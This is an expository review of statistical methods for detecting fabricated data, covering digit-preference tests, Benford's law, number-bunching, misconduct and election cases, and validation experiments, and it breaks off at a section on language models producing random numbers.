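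Burns thought that people might do better with meaningful quantities. In his first experiment, 127 students estimated nine quantities, such as the length of the Indus and the population of Philadelphia. The correct answers began with each digit from 1 to 9 once, so neither correct answers nor guesses spread evenly across the digits would have followed Benford's law. A second experiment, completed by 290 students, used a larger set of questions. In both experiments, the first digits of the students' answers were closer to Benford's law than to an even split, except that too many answers began with 5.

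The table compares Burns's second experiment with the earlier studies. Each figure is the percentage of answers that began with that digit.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Make up a six-digit number | 15 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Make up a four-digit number | 13 | 9 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
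| First four-digit number that comes to mind | 24 | 12 | 11 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| First number from 1000 to 9999 that comes to mind | 52 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Estimate a real quantity | 24 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The excess of 5s came largely from round answers such as 500 or 5,000. About 12 percent of answers with at least two non-zero digits began with 5, compared with 19 percent of all answers. Burns speculates that people who couldn't decide between, say, 100 and 1,000 chose a number in between.

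Burns concluded that this pattern comes from the way people generate numbers and that they don't have a general sense of which first digits are common. He also had students choose from nine possible answers, one for each first digit. If they had absorbed the pattern from seeing so many numbers that follow Benford's law, they should have favoured answers that began with 1. But they chose such answers only 14 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when they made up their own.

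Burns (2020), in *Do people fit to Benford's law*, argues for measuring how strongly people lean towards Benford's law rather than asking whether they fit it. He calls this lean a "Benford bias" and measures it by the share of the variation in people's first digits that the law explains. That share was 43 percent in one of his earlier experiments and 52 percent in the other. In the second, even answers that followed the law would have scored only about 73 percent. In a new experiment, 317 people predicted the outputs of an unfamiliar system after seeing examples that began equally often with each digit, and the law still explained 40 percent of the variation. However, any tendency to use low first digits more than high ones would raise this measure, so a high score doesn't show that people follow the law's exact proportions.

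### Preferences that depend on the task

People avoid round numbers when they try to look random, but otherwise they often prefer them. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people for numbers they thought others would produce, or simply for numbers above a stated minimum. Multiples of 10 and 100 were very common, and multiples of 5, 50 and 500 were fairly common. Similarly, 5 was the rarest digit in the invented lottery results but far too common as the first digit of Burns's estimates.

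*Number preferences in lotteries* found that almost all the most popular combinations in real lotteries were numerical sequences or spatial patterns, which suggests that players don't necessarily try to look random. They chose these combinations far more often than chance would predict, although they spread their numbers fairly evenly over the available range.

When adults make up long lists of numbers, their most consistent preference is a slight one for small numbers, especially 1, 2 and 3. But when people choose a single digit from 0 to 9, they pick 7 most often and rarely pick 1. Zero is also unpopular in several of the studies that Grigoriev reviews. People avoid the ends of the range in some single choices, but 1 is the most common digit in the invented lottery results. A leading 1 is even more common when people are asked for a number from 1000 to 9999.

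Therefore, no list of favourite digits applies to everyone or every task. An examiner looking only for too many 7s could miss an invented list with too many 1s and too few 5s. A chi-square test could detect either pattern, provided that honest data of the same kind should have uniformly distributed digits.

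## How these habits show in invented data

Someone who invents experimental results has to choose the leading digits of each number carefully, because they determine whether the results support the desired conclusion. The last digits make almost no difference, so the person is likely to fill them in by habit. In many honest measurements the last digits are distributed almost uniformly, so an uneven distribution gives an examiner a reason to look more closely.

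### Why the last digits matter

The US Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* illustrates the argument with radioactivity counts. (The office oversees investigations of misconduct in federally funded health research.) Suppose a scientist counts the same sample three times and gets 5179, 5118 and 5134. The 51 stays the same because it reflects how radioactive the sample is, while the last two digits vary by chance. Over many samples, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often.

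A scientist who makes up the count has to start it with 51 or something close, but any two digits could follow. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, make the same point about elections. Changing the last digit of a vote count adds nine votes at most, so a cheating official has little reason to think about that digit. They add that an examiner rarely knows how the leading digits should be distributed, because that depends on the electorate and the candidates, but last digits should be close to uniform in almost any honest election.

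A careful fabricator would want uniform last digits too, so the argument also depends on people finding them hard to produce. In the experiment with invented lottery results, many people failed even when they tried. Beber and Scacco describe two more experiments that support this. Boland and Hutchinson asked 458 students for 25 random digits each, and 70 percent never wrote the same digit twice in a row, compared with 8 percent expected by chance. In an experiment closer to real fraud, Diekmann asked 37 students to invent four-digit regression coefficients, which measure the strength of a statistical relationship, to support a particular claim. The last digits of their numbers were significantly uneven, but those of real coefficients from a sociology journal were not.

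### When honest last digits are uniform

Beber and Scacco prove that the last digits 0 to 9 occur equally often if the distribution of the numbers is close to a straight line over each stretch of ten values and approaches zero at both ends. Suppose a party's vote counts cluster around 250. Counts become more common from 200 to 209, so slightly more of them end in 9 than in 0. They become less common from 300 to 309, so slightly more end in 0 than in 9. Over the whole range, these differences cancel out.

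They also simulated eight kinds of distribution with various averages and spreads. The last digits were uneven when the standard deviation was below about 10, because the numbers covered too few values. The last digits were also uneven when many counts were very small, or when counts piled up at a fixed maximum, as they would if every polling station had the same number of voters and nearly all voters chose one party.

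For measurements, the spread matters relative to the last recorded place. If weights have a standard deviation of 2 grams, a scale that reads to the nearest gram gives too narrow a range of numbers for the test. A scale that reads to a hundredth of a gram gives a standard deviation of 200 units in the last place, which is plenty.

Rounding can make honest digits very uneven. Walter and Richards, in *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, used a map to measure the distances from Brady, Texas, to 50 places near the state's border. When they measured to the nearest 1/64 inch, the last digits had a chi-square value of 8, well below the usual threshold of 16.9. When they measured to the nearest quarter-inch, the value rose to 89.6, because only four final digits were possible. Changing the units can also make them uneven. Converting the finer measurements to kilometres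 gave a value of 10.8 with one map scale and 21.2 with another.

They then invented a second set of 50 distances, and its last digits passed with a value of 6.8. This is weak evidence against the test, since each digit is expected only five times in 50 numbers and a modest preference would be hard to detect. But the honest distances that failed are a problem for an examiner who has only the suspect data. Walter and Richards argue that the examiner needs to compare them with undisputed data of the same kind to tell whether fabrication or something else made the digits uneven.

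### What examiners count

The simplest test is a chi-square test on the last digits. It relies on people's preferences for certain digits, but the examiner doesn't need to know in advance which ones the fabricator prefers.

To look for repeat avoidance, an examiner can count the numbers whose last two digits match, such as 277 or 5,144. If the last digit is uniform and independent of the one before it, the two have a one-in-ten chance of matching, even if the second-to-last digits aren't uniform.

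Among 400 genuine numbers, about 40 should end in a matching pair of digits, with a standard deviation of 6 (the square root of 400 × 0.1 × 0.9). If only 20 do, the count is 3.3 standard deviations too low. Only about one genuine list in 5,000 would have so few. The test is much weaker for short lists, since a list of 40 genuine numbers has a 1.5 percent chance of containing no matching pairs.

Beber and Scacco extend this test to digits that are close together. They arrange the digits in a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. The last two digits should be neighbours on this circle in 20 percent of numbers and further apart in 70 percent. In experiments, people write too many neighbouring pairs, such as 12, and too few distant ones, such as 38.

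Benford's law can test numbers that cover several powers of ten. A fabricator's first digits may roughly fit the law, either by habit or because the desired results happen to have suitable sizes. Second digits are harder to get right because the law favors low digits only slightly, while made-up second digits tend to be more even. Among 400 numbers, the law predicts about 48 zeros in second place, compared with 40 if the digits were uniform. The difference is only a little more than one standard deviation, so this test needs a lot of data. For the third digit and beyond, a Benford test is almost the same as a test for uniform digits.

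The political scientist Walter Mebane applied the second-digit version of Benford's law to vote counts. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, dispute the law's use on election returns. Beber and Scacco prefer last digits because these should be uniform under much weaker assumptions than Benford's law requires.

All these tests use one or two digits of each number. Simonsohn (2019), in *Number-Bunching*, proposes a test that uses the whole number and checks whether the same values recur too often. The test scores each entry by how many times its value appears in the data, then averages the scores. For the values 11, 15 and 15, the scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the average is 1.67.

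Simonsohn finds the average to expect from honest data by splitting each number at the decimal point and shuffling the decimal parts. For example, 52.45 and 61.27 might become 52.27 and 61.45. Each decimal part still appears as often as before, so uneven last digits alone can't make the data fail. The method assumes that the decimals are unrelated to the whole numbers, which is reasonable if the scale is much more precise than the experiment needs.

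People mainly avoid repeating a digit soon after using it, so invented data can still contain an excess of repeated values. Someone who fills in hundreds of rows may return to a favourite value without noticing. Copying rows from one part of a dataset to another would also cause bunching, so the test doesn't depend on any one habit.

### Cases from the Office of Research Integrity

In one case, investigators from the Office of Research Integrity compared two sets of radioactivity counts from the same notebook. Printed tapes from the counting machine supported one set. The scientist couldn't have measured the other set, because he had never cut out the radioactive spots that he needed to put in the machine. The last digits of the unsupported counts differed significantly from a uniform distribution, while those of the supported counts did not.

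Walter and Richards, in *Using Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data*, give figures for what appears to be the same case. The chi-square value for the last digits was 11.3 for the 222 unquestioned counts and 27.1 for the 252 questioned ones. Digits from real counts would produce a value as high as 27.1 only about once in 700 tries. The scientist admitted that he had made up the numbers from rough visual estimates after running out of supplies. According to the Office of Research Integrity, he accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funds, but Walter and Richards report a two-year exclusion from funding and a three-year exclusion from advisory committees.

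In another case, a scientist's notebooks didn't support one column of a published table. Walter and Richards describe what seems to be this case, an experiment on how cell cultures reacted to five doses of a bacterial toxin. For the lowest dose, the digits after the first had a chi-square value of 26.2, compared with 5.9 to 9.1 for the other four doses. With five columns of genuine data, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 1 percent. A coincidence is even less likely if that column was already suspect because of the notebooks.

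The scientist agreed to retract five articles and correct four others, and he accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funding. The government also recovered more than $1 million from two universities. Beber and Scacco list this among the cases in which the researcher admitted wrongdoing, but according to their footnote he agreed only that the data were "flawed". Walter and Richards likewise say he didn't admit guilt.

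Arithmetic can reveal some invented data. In a study of blood flow in rats' legs, a researcher reported the weights of 28 muscles and other body parts for each of six rats. Many of the weights for two rats had one more digit than the others, and the extra digit was always 5. As the Office of Research Integrity's *Statistical Forensics* explains, halving a number can add only a 0 or a 5 to the end, so the researcher had probably averaged the weights of other rats. Investigators then checked the carcasses and found that nobody had dissected two of them. The researcher accepted a finding of misconduct.

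Walter and Richards also describe a case in which genuine digits were far from uniform. An investigator had recorded the times of electrical spikes in muscle fibres. A computer calculated each time as the average of two consecutive whole numbers, which always ends in .5, and rounded it to the nearest even number. All 1,026 unquestioned times were therefore even, but 58 of the 230 questioned ones were odd. A simple test for uniform last digits would have made the unquestioned times look more suspicious.

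In the radioactivity and rat cases, there was also physical evidence that the scientist hadn't made the measurements, so proving fabrication didn't depend on the digits alone. These cases therefore show that invented data can have uneven digits, but not how often they do. Beber and Scacco note that the office relied partly on digit evidence in its most notorious case, the Baltimore case, and that its findings were overturned on appeal.

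### Disputed cell counts

Pitt and Hill, in *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, had more comparison data than most examiners do. They analysed about ten years of notebooks from one laboratory, where ten researchers had used the same or similar methods to study how radiation affects cells. The researchers copied cell counts from the display of an electronic counter, and they also grew the surviving cells in sets of three dishes and counted the colonies by hand. Pitt and Hill suspected one of the ten and compared his data with the other nine researchers' data.

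| Measure | Suspected researcher | Nine colleagues | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square for last digits, electronic counts | 456.4 | 16.0 | 9 on average |
| Chi-square for last digits, colony counts | 200.7 | 1.7 | 9 on average |
| Electronic counts ending in a matching pair | 12.3% | 9.9% | 10% |
| Colony triples that contain their own average | 51% | 19% | about 16% for the suspected researcher |

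The suspected researcher's 5,155 electronic counts ended most often in 2, 5 or 9 and least often in 4. More than twice as many ended in 2 as in 4. His colleagues' digits all passed the test, although the last digits of their colony counts were spread so evenly that genuine data would be that even only about four times in a thousand.

The suspected researcher's counts had 636 matching pairs, about 120 (5.6 standard deviations) more than expected, whereas repeat avoidance predicts a shortage. An examiner who looked only for a shortage would have missed the excess. If he did invent the counts, either the bias against repeats seen in experiments didn't affect him or some other habit outweighed it.

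The last row of the table reports a test of a guess about how someone might invent a set of three counts. The experiment depends on their average, so the easiest method is to write down the desired average as one count, then add and subtract roughly equal amounts to get the other two. For an average of 80, this might give 80, 91 and 69. Pitt and Hill therefore looked for sets in which one count equalled the rounded average of all three.

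To calculate how often this happens by chance, they treated the three counts as independent draws from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. The probability is about 0.26 when the average count is 20 and less than 0.14 when it is 100. Adding the probabilities for all 1,343 of the suspected researcher's sets gave an expected total of about 220, with a standard deviation of 13. The actual total was 690. His colleagues had 109 such sets out of 572, about as many as the model predicts.

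Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, and the colleagues' results make it unlikely that the method or the equipment caused it. Pitt and Hill conclude that the researcher didn't obtain his data in the same way as the others. This doesn't prove that he made up the data, because the analysis can't show what he did instead.

Helene Hill (not the Hill who studied invented six-digit numbers) wasn't a neutral examiner either, because she worked in the laboratory and had years earlier accused a colleague of fabricating data. Her accusation also rested on experiments that others couldn't reproduce, and on one experiment that she and a research assistant had observed. According to Judge Scirica's 2011 appeals court opinion in *United States ex rel. Hill v. University of Medicine & Dentistry*, a university committee investigated in 2001 and found too little evidence to continue. The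 Office of Research Integrity analysed the data independently and reached the same conclusion. Hill then gave the committee statistical evidence, which it judged insufficient on its own.

The data had supported a grant application, so Hill sued under a law that lets private citizens bring cases over false claims for government money. A district court ruled for the university and the two scientists, and the appeals court agreed in 2011. To win, Hill had to show that the data were false and that the defendants knew it. The court held that she had shown only a scientific disagreement about the data's reliability. Pitt and Hill published their full analysis after this ruling, so the judges did not assess that article. Three inquiries and two courts declined to uphold the fabrication charge, and it remains an allegation.

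### Election returns

Beber and Scacco first tried their tests on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, in which they knew of no fraud allegations. The last digits of vote counts from 5,976 wards were close to uniform. They then obtained the handwritten result sheets for all 204 wards of Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election. A typical sheet listed about 13 polling stations, and a single official seemed to have filled it in.

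The last digits in the Nigerian results were clearly uneven. An honest election would produce digits this uneven about 1 percent of the time for the ruling party's votes, and less than 0.01 percent of the time for the main opposition party's votes, the number of registered voters or the total votes. Almost three times as many wards failed the test as chance would predict, so a few unusual wards don't explain the result.

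However, the digits didn't show the habits that Beber and Scacco expected from the psychology experiments. Matching pairs were, if anything, too common, and the evidence of too many neighbouring digits was weak. Distant pairs were suspiciously rare in 20 wards, when chance would produce about ten at most. Beber and Scacco suggest that the other pair tests were too weak to detect anything in small wards. This could explain why they found no shortage of matching pairs, but not the possible excess.

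The clearest irregularity was an excess of final zeros. Among the numbers that didn't end in zero, the last digits weren't significantly uneven (p = 0.11). People don't usually favour zero when they try to write random digits, but an honest but tired official might well round 287 to 290.

Beber and Scacco give reasons to doubt this innocent explanation. If officials had rounded the total votes, the totals would often have disagreed with the sum of the parties' votes. But wards with suspicious digits didn't have more addition errors than others, and may have had fewer. Beber and Scacco think some officials chose a round total first and worked backwards to party votes that added up to it. Officials in large wards would also have had more numbers to process, and so more reason to round, but large wards weren't significantly more likely to fail the chi-square test than small ones.

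They then compared two presidential elections in Senegal. In 2000, when the election was widely considered clean, the last digits were close to uniform. In 2007, when the result was controversial, they were significantly uneven, and zero was the most common. If election officials in the region routinely rounded their counts, the excess of zeros should have appeared in 2000 too. The comparison is useful, but it relies mostly on press reports to establish which election was clean, and officials may have changed how they recorded votes in those seven years.

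Observers and journalists also reported fraud in Nigerian elections, including result sheets that officials filled in away from the polling stations, though some of these reports concerned other states or the 2007 election. The digits make it hard to believe that officials in Plateau state wrote down exact counts everywhere, but fraud in particular wards is an inference that no admission or court ruling has confirmed. Mack and Stoetzer later tested the last-digit method in *Detecting election fraud* and found that it couldn't reliably identify manipulated counts.

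### Hand-sanitizer weights

In 2018, *Psychological Science* published three experiments on how to get workers in Chinese factories to use more hand sanitizer. The researchers gave some workers a less convenient dispenser alongside the usual one, hoping the usual one would seem more attractive by comparison. They measured each worker's daily use by weighing the dispensers. The effects were very large, averaging more than one standard deviation.

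The authors had posted their data online. *In Press at Psychological Science* (Yu, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), a post on the research blog Data Colada, described irregularities in all three experiments. In the first, the article said that the scale was accurate to 5 grams, but 8.4 percent of the weights weren't multiples of 5, and far too many of those ended in 3 or 7. In the third, where the scale read to a hundredth of a gram, about three times as many weights ended in 6 as in 3. Yu, Nelson and Simonsohn also checked other datasets measured in grams, including soup consumption and the size of bullfrogs, and found uniform last digits in all of them.

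The second experiment also had uneven last digits, with a chi-square value of 43.5 for 1,600 weights. More strangely, the daily averages for use in two rooms had a correlation of 0.94 before the experimenters changed anything. When Yu and colleagues repeatedly divided the same workers into two groups at random, the correlation was usually about 0.7 and reached 0.94 only 96 times in a million. Digit preferences couldn't have caused such a high correlation, so it is separate evidence that something was wrong with the data.

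The following year, Simonsohn applied the number-bunching test to the second and third experiments. When he shuffled the decimals, values repeated as often as in the second experiment only 23 times in 10,000, and as often as in the third less than once in a million. The test found nothing unusual in an undisputed set of animal carcass weights or in simulated data. Rounding doesn't explain the bunching, because the most common values included unrounded ones such as 53.29, and leaving out round values made it more surprising.

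Simonsohn also found that the same decimals were common in both experiments. The decimal .27 was the most common in the third experiment and the third most common in the second. The decimals' frequencies in the two experiments had a correlation of 0.54, although honest data should show none. The experiments took place three years apart in different factories, with different scales and different people weighing the sanitizer. A shared source for the numbers would explain the similarity, and one possible source is a person who favoured the same decimals both times.

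The journal issued a correction and an expression of concern in December 2018. After reading a draft of Simonsohn's post in 2019, the first two authors asked the journal to retract the article. They had said that they couldn't explain some of the irregularities and that many other people had handled the data. Yu and colleagues didn't identify who was responsible and said that accusing a person requires much stronger evidence than distrusting a dataset.

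## How well digit tests catch fabricated data

The cases in the previous section were discovered because something about the data looked wrong, so they can't show how often invented data go unnoticed. To measure that, a few researchers have run digit tests on data they asked people to invent.

### Students who invented regression coefficients

*Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (Diekmann, 2004) describes three experiments in which 37 students invented regression coefficients. The students had to make the numbers look like the results of a real analysis and support the claim that higher unemployment benefits make unemployment last longer.

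In the first two experiments, 23 students made up ten coefficients each. The pooled first digits passed the test against Benford's law both times, although one result was borderline (p = 0.054). The second digits failed both times (p = 0.001 and 0.005). In the 2007 journal version, Diekmann calls it surprising that small first digits were the most common in faked numbers too.

Pooled digits can hide differences between people, so in the third experiment Diekmann asked 14 students for 100 coefficients each. They had about 35 minutes, and only four finished. He tested each student's digits separately against the frequencies Benford's law predicts for each position.

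| Digit tested | Students who failed, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| First | 3 |
| Second | 10 |
| Third | 12 |
| Fourth | 13 |

If the digits were genuine, fewer than one student in 14 should fail a test at the 5 percent level. The only student whose fourth digits passed had written just 26 coefficients.

This is good evidence that the later digits of invented numbers are more useful for detecting fabrication than the first. But the students were filling in a form under time pressure, and a scientist with more time and more at stake might invent more convincing numbers. Diekmann also tested published coefficients only as a pooled group, so the experiment doesn't show how many honest researchers would individually fail the same test.

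### Researchers paid to fabricate data

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) reports two experiments with more determined fabricators, which had appeared a year earlier in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*. Hartgerink and three colleagues paid psychology researchers to fabricate results and offered a bonus for the three datasets that were hardest to detect. They compared the fabricated data with genuine results from the Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories repeated the same well-known experiments.

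Each test's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated dataset looks more suspicious on the test than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A score below 0.5 means the genuine data tend to look more suspicious.

Only the second experiment included digit tests. In it, 28 researchers, mostly from Dutch universities, invented results for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and are slower when the word spells a different colour. For each of 25 imaginary participants, they made up an average response time and a standard deviation for matching words, and another pair for mismatched words. They could work on the data for as long as they liked before an interview. Each received 100 euros, and the three winners received another 100. The comparison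 group was 21 genuine datasets.

| Test | AUROC | Datasets flagged at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 | At most 2 of 28 fabricated and 2 of 21 genuine |
| First digits (Benford's law) | 0.02 to 0.55 | 18 to 28 fabricated, 13 to 21 genuine |
| Relations between variables | 0.55 to 0.83 | Not given |
| Size of the effect | 0.98 | Not given |
| Variation in the standard deviations | 1.00 | All fabricated and all genuine |

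The last-digit tests did no better than guessing. The Benford's law tests did worse because the law doesn't hold for response times. Hardly anyone takes less than 50 milliseconds or more than two seconds to respond, so the averages cover too narrow a range. The Benford tests on averages flagged every dataset, genuine and fabricated, and the fabricated averages were closer to Benford's law than the genuine ones. Hartgerink and colleagues had expected the Benford test to be useless for response times.

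The failure of the last-digit tests was more surprising. They failed partly because each test used only 25 numbers, although Hartgerink gives 50 as the usual minimum. In the radiobiology laboratory discussed earlier, the suspected researcher's 5,155 electronic counts had a chi-square value of 456. A test on 25 numbers would detect a digit preference that strong only about 13 percent of the time, and it would need about 180 numbers to detect it 80 percent of the time.

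A sample of 180 numbers is enough only if all of them are invented. If a quarter are, the digit preference in the whole dataset is a quarter as strong. Chi-square depends on the squares of the differences between observed and expected frequencies, so the test then needs 16 times as many numbers, or almost 2,900.

But small samples may not be the whole explanation. Three of Diekmann's students wrote fewer than 30 coefficients, and two of them still failed the test on the fourth digit. The pooled last digits of the fabricated response times were also fairly even, although pooling could have hidden preferences that differed from person to person. Nineteen of the 28 researchers used a random number generator, which can produce even last digits, yet the tests did no better on the nine who didn't. These researchers may have been better at the task than Diekmann's students, or less hurried.

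Other features of the data revealed the fabrication. The fabricators made the Stroop effect too large, and only three of their 28 effects were within the range of the genuine ones. The standard deviations in their data also varied too little from one imaginary participant to the next.

The tests on relations between variables had mixed results. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of depression and anxiety measures, which should be highly correlated in genuine data. A fabricator may not know about such a correlation or may find it hard to imitate. People with slower average response times also tend to have times that vary more between trials. Tests of this relation had an AUROC of 0.82 for matching words and 0.83 for mismatched words. A test of the relation between the two sets of standard deviations had an AUROC of only 0.55.

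The test of variation in standard deviations got a perfect score because it ranked every fabricated dataset as more suspicious than every genuine one. At the usual threshold, however, it would have flagged all 49 datasets, including the genuine ones. It worked only because Hartgerink and colleagues had genuine data for comparison, and they warn that such a clean separation is probably specific to this sample.

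In the first experiment, 39 researchers invented results for four studies of anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number mentioned in the question. They invented only summary results, so there were no digit tests. Again, the fabricated effects were too large, with a median correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.66 in the genuine data. The best test of the standard deviations had an AUROC of 0.83. At a strict threshold, it caught nine of the 39 fabricated datasets and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones. Another version, which wrongly assumed that answers varied equally in all four studies, flagged all 75 datasets, both genuine and fabricated.

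### Newer comparisons

*Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared retracted psychology articles with legitimate ones. Effect sizes were noticeably larger in the retracted articles, but three other methods did no better than chance. One was the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, if 20 people answer on a whole-number scale, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 is impossible.

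The result for effect sizes agrees with Hartgerink's, but retracted articles are a biased sample because they include only the cases that somebody caught. Implausibly large effects may be partly why those articles came under suspicion.

Tests based on Benford's law have worked better in other fields. Crone cites studies in medicine, accounting and biology in which they distinguished fraudulent articles from legitimate ones. However, Crone notes that psychological data seldom meet the law's conditions, and that the tests need at least 250 observations.

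*Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* reports almost perfect detection using digit frequencies. The researchers took genetic measurements from 100 tumour samples, used software to create 50 fake samples in three different ways, and trained machine-learning programs to tell real samples from fake ones. This method doesn't assume that genuine digits follow a particular law, but the programs learned from labelled examples of both kinds. An examiner with one suspect dataset rarely has other fabrications by the same person to train a program on.

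### Honest data that fail

Genuine numbers can fail a digit test, as the rounded map distances in the previous section did. Diekmann found another example in 1,457 regression coefficients from the *American Journal of Sociology*. Their first digits differed significantly from Benford's law (p = 0.007), mostly because 10.1 percent were 5s instead of the expected 7.9 percent. An earlier sample of about 1,000 coefficients from the journal had passed. Averages, standard deviations and correlations from the journal fitted the law much worse.

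An instrument can have the same effect on last digits. A traditional mercury blood pressure gauge has a mark every 2 millimetres, so a careful nurse writes down only even numbers. If the five even digits are equally common, the chi-square value equals the number of readings. Fifty honest readings would give a value of 50, about three times the usual threshold of 16.9. If the nurse rounded to the nearest 10, the value would be 450.

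The last digits of ages can be uneven because people who don't know their exact age, or don't care to give it, may choose one ending in 0 or 5. Suppose one person in ten does this and all last digits would otherwise be equally common. Then 28 percent of ages end in 0 or 5 instead of 20 percent, and a list of 400 ages has a chi-square value of about 25. If 15 percent of people rounded, the ages would be about as uneven as the suspected researcher's cell counts.

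An examiner can sometimes tell honest rounding from fabrication. Rounding adds 0s and 5s, but these were among the three least common digits when people invented lottery results. The examiner can leave out the numbers ending in 0 or 5 and test whether the other eight final digits are evenly spread, much as Beber and Scacco did with final zeros in Nigeria. Honest rounding should leave those eight digits roughly even. This test doesn't help if the digits are uneven because a gauge shows only even numbers or because the data were converted between units. The examiner then needs the comparison data that Walter and Richards recommend.

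### How many flagged datasets are fabricated

As in the earlier example with coin flips, most flagged datasets can be honest if fabrication is rare. Suppose 2 percent of datasets are fabricated, and a test catches half of those but also flags 5 percent of honest datasets. Out of 10,000 datasets:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
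| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 100 of the 590 flagged datasets, or 17 percent, are fabricated. Passing the test lowers the chance that a dataset is fabricated only from 2 percent to 1.1 percent. Even in Hartgerink's best case, where the test catches every fabricated dataset, only 29 percent of the flagged datasets are fabricated.

The 2 percent figure is a rough guess. It comes from Fanelli's 2009 review of surveys, in which 1.97 percent of scientists admitted to misconduct, according to Crone. Some guilty scientists presumably didn't admit it, which would make the figure too low. But a scientist who fabricated data once may also have published many genuine datasets, so the share of fabricated datasets could be lower than the share of scientists who have fabricated one. Crone also cites a study by Stricker and Günther, who found that journals had retracted about 0.8 in every 10,000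 psychology articles for misconduct. If that were the true rate of fabrication, only about one in 1,200 flagged datasets would be fabricated.

The same test is much more useful when investigators already have a reason for suspicion. It flags fabricated datasets ten times as often as honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by ten. If the probability of fabrication starts at 2 percent, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 10:49, a probability of about 17 percent. If missing notebooks had already made the odds even, a flag would raise them to 10:1, a probability of about 91 percent.

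A second failed test justifies multiplying the odds of fabrication by ten again only if honest data that fail the first test are no more likely than other honest data to fail the second. Rounding breaks this condition because it can both make the last digits uneven and create too many repeated values.

### What a fabricator gains by knowing the tests

The researchers who fabricated data for Hartgerink's experiments knew that it would face statistical tests, but not which ones. The fabricators in Diekmann's experiments weren't told exactly what the examiner would look for either, so the evidence on how well digit tests catch people who know what to expect is indirect.

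In Neuringer's experiment, students learned to pass specific tests of randomness after a computer repeatedly gave them their scores. An instruction alone wasn't enough for many of the people who invented lottery results. People working unaided seem to need feedback as well as a clear goal. A fabricator with a computer can get that feedback by running a published test on the invented data, then change the numbers until they pass. Hartgerink and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that keeping the methods secret would leave fewer people able to check suspicious data.

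A random number generator is a more direct way to avoid human habits, but it had mixed results in the two experiments. In the first, 11 of the 39 researchers used one, and their exaggerated effects were harder to spot. The average AUROC for effect size was 0.60 for this group and 0.80 for the others. In the second, effect sizes detected fabricated data equally well whether or not the researchers had used a generator. The groups were small, and because the researchers chose their own methods, those who used generators may also have known more statistics.

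One reason to expect mixed results is that a generator draws values from whatever distribution the fabricator specifies. If the fabricator specifies too large a difference between two groups, the simulated participants will show that difference, however random their last digits are.

Some researchers in the second experiment started from genuine Many Labs data because they thought this would make their fabrications harder to detect. The tests still did well overall, but Hartgerink and colleagues didn't analyse this group separately. Fabricators who borrow data also risk someone finding the source. In the LaCour case, which Hartgerink cites, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow obtained the dataset behind the fabrication and saw that the published numbers were almost a simple transformation of it.

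Digit tests are probably the easiest checks for fabrication to beat once a fabricator knows about them. The expected pattern is public and is usually an even spread of last digits, which a ten-sided die can produce. A fabricator can also avoid exaggerated effects by looking up the usual size of the effect. Matching the relations between many variables is harder, because the fabricator needs genuine data of the same kind and has to guess which relations an examiner will check.

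### Screening and accusation

Pitt and Hill, in *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data*, want statistical tests to be as routine as the software that checks manuscripts for plagiarism. They accept that the last-digit test isn't foolproof, and say an examiner should first have evidence that the last digits of such data ought to be uniform. That evidence could come from a probability model of the experiment, a simulation, or undisputed data collected under the same protocol. Their laboratory had unusually good evidence, because it had thousands of counts from one machine and the digits recorded by the suspected researcher's colleagues passed the test.

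*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* argues against widespread use of such tools, especially by automatic software, because a test can easily miss fabricated data, which may look odd in only one respect. A test can also go badly wrong when its assumptions fail, as happened when one based on Benford's law flagged genuine response times. Hartgerink criticises Carlisle for applying a method from one misconduct case to about 5,000 clinical trials without validating it further. Among that many trials, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag almost 250 honest ones.

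Benford's law is the least well supported of the digit tests. In *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection. Facts and Legends*, Diekmann and Jann strongly doubt that it can separate manipulated estimates from honest ones. Diekmann's experiments support that view for first digits, but less so for later ones.

Uneven digits are harder to check than a passage flagged by plagiarism software, which an editor can compare with the original in minutes. Somebody has to find the notebooks, learn how the instrument rounds and obtain comparable data, and an honest scientist who kept poor records may be unable to explain the result. This work, and the risk to honest scientists, are easier to justify in a misconduct inquiry, where fabrication is more likely to begin with. Hartgerink and colleagues support using the better-performing tests in such inquiries alongside other evidence. They also support using them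 to screen submitted articles, provided that someone who doesn't know the test results then examines the flagged data.

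## What language models produce when asked for random numbers

Someone who wants a hundred random numbers from a language model can ask for one number in each of a hundred separate requests, or ask for a list in one request. Separate requests tend to produce the same few numbers, and the model can't correct for this because it has no access to its earlier answers. The numbers in a list are spread more evenly, but each one depends on those before it, and the same number appears twice in a row less often than it would by chance.

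### One number per request

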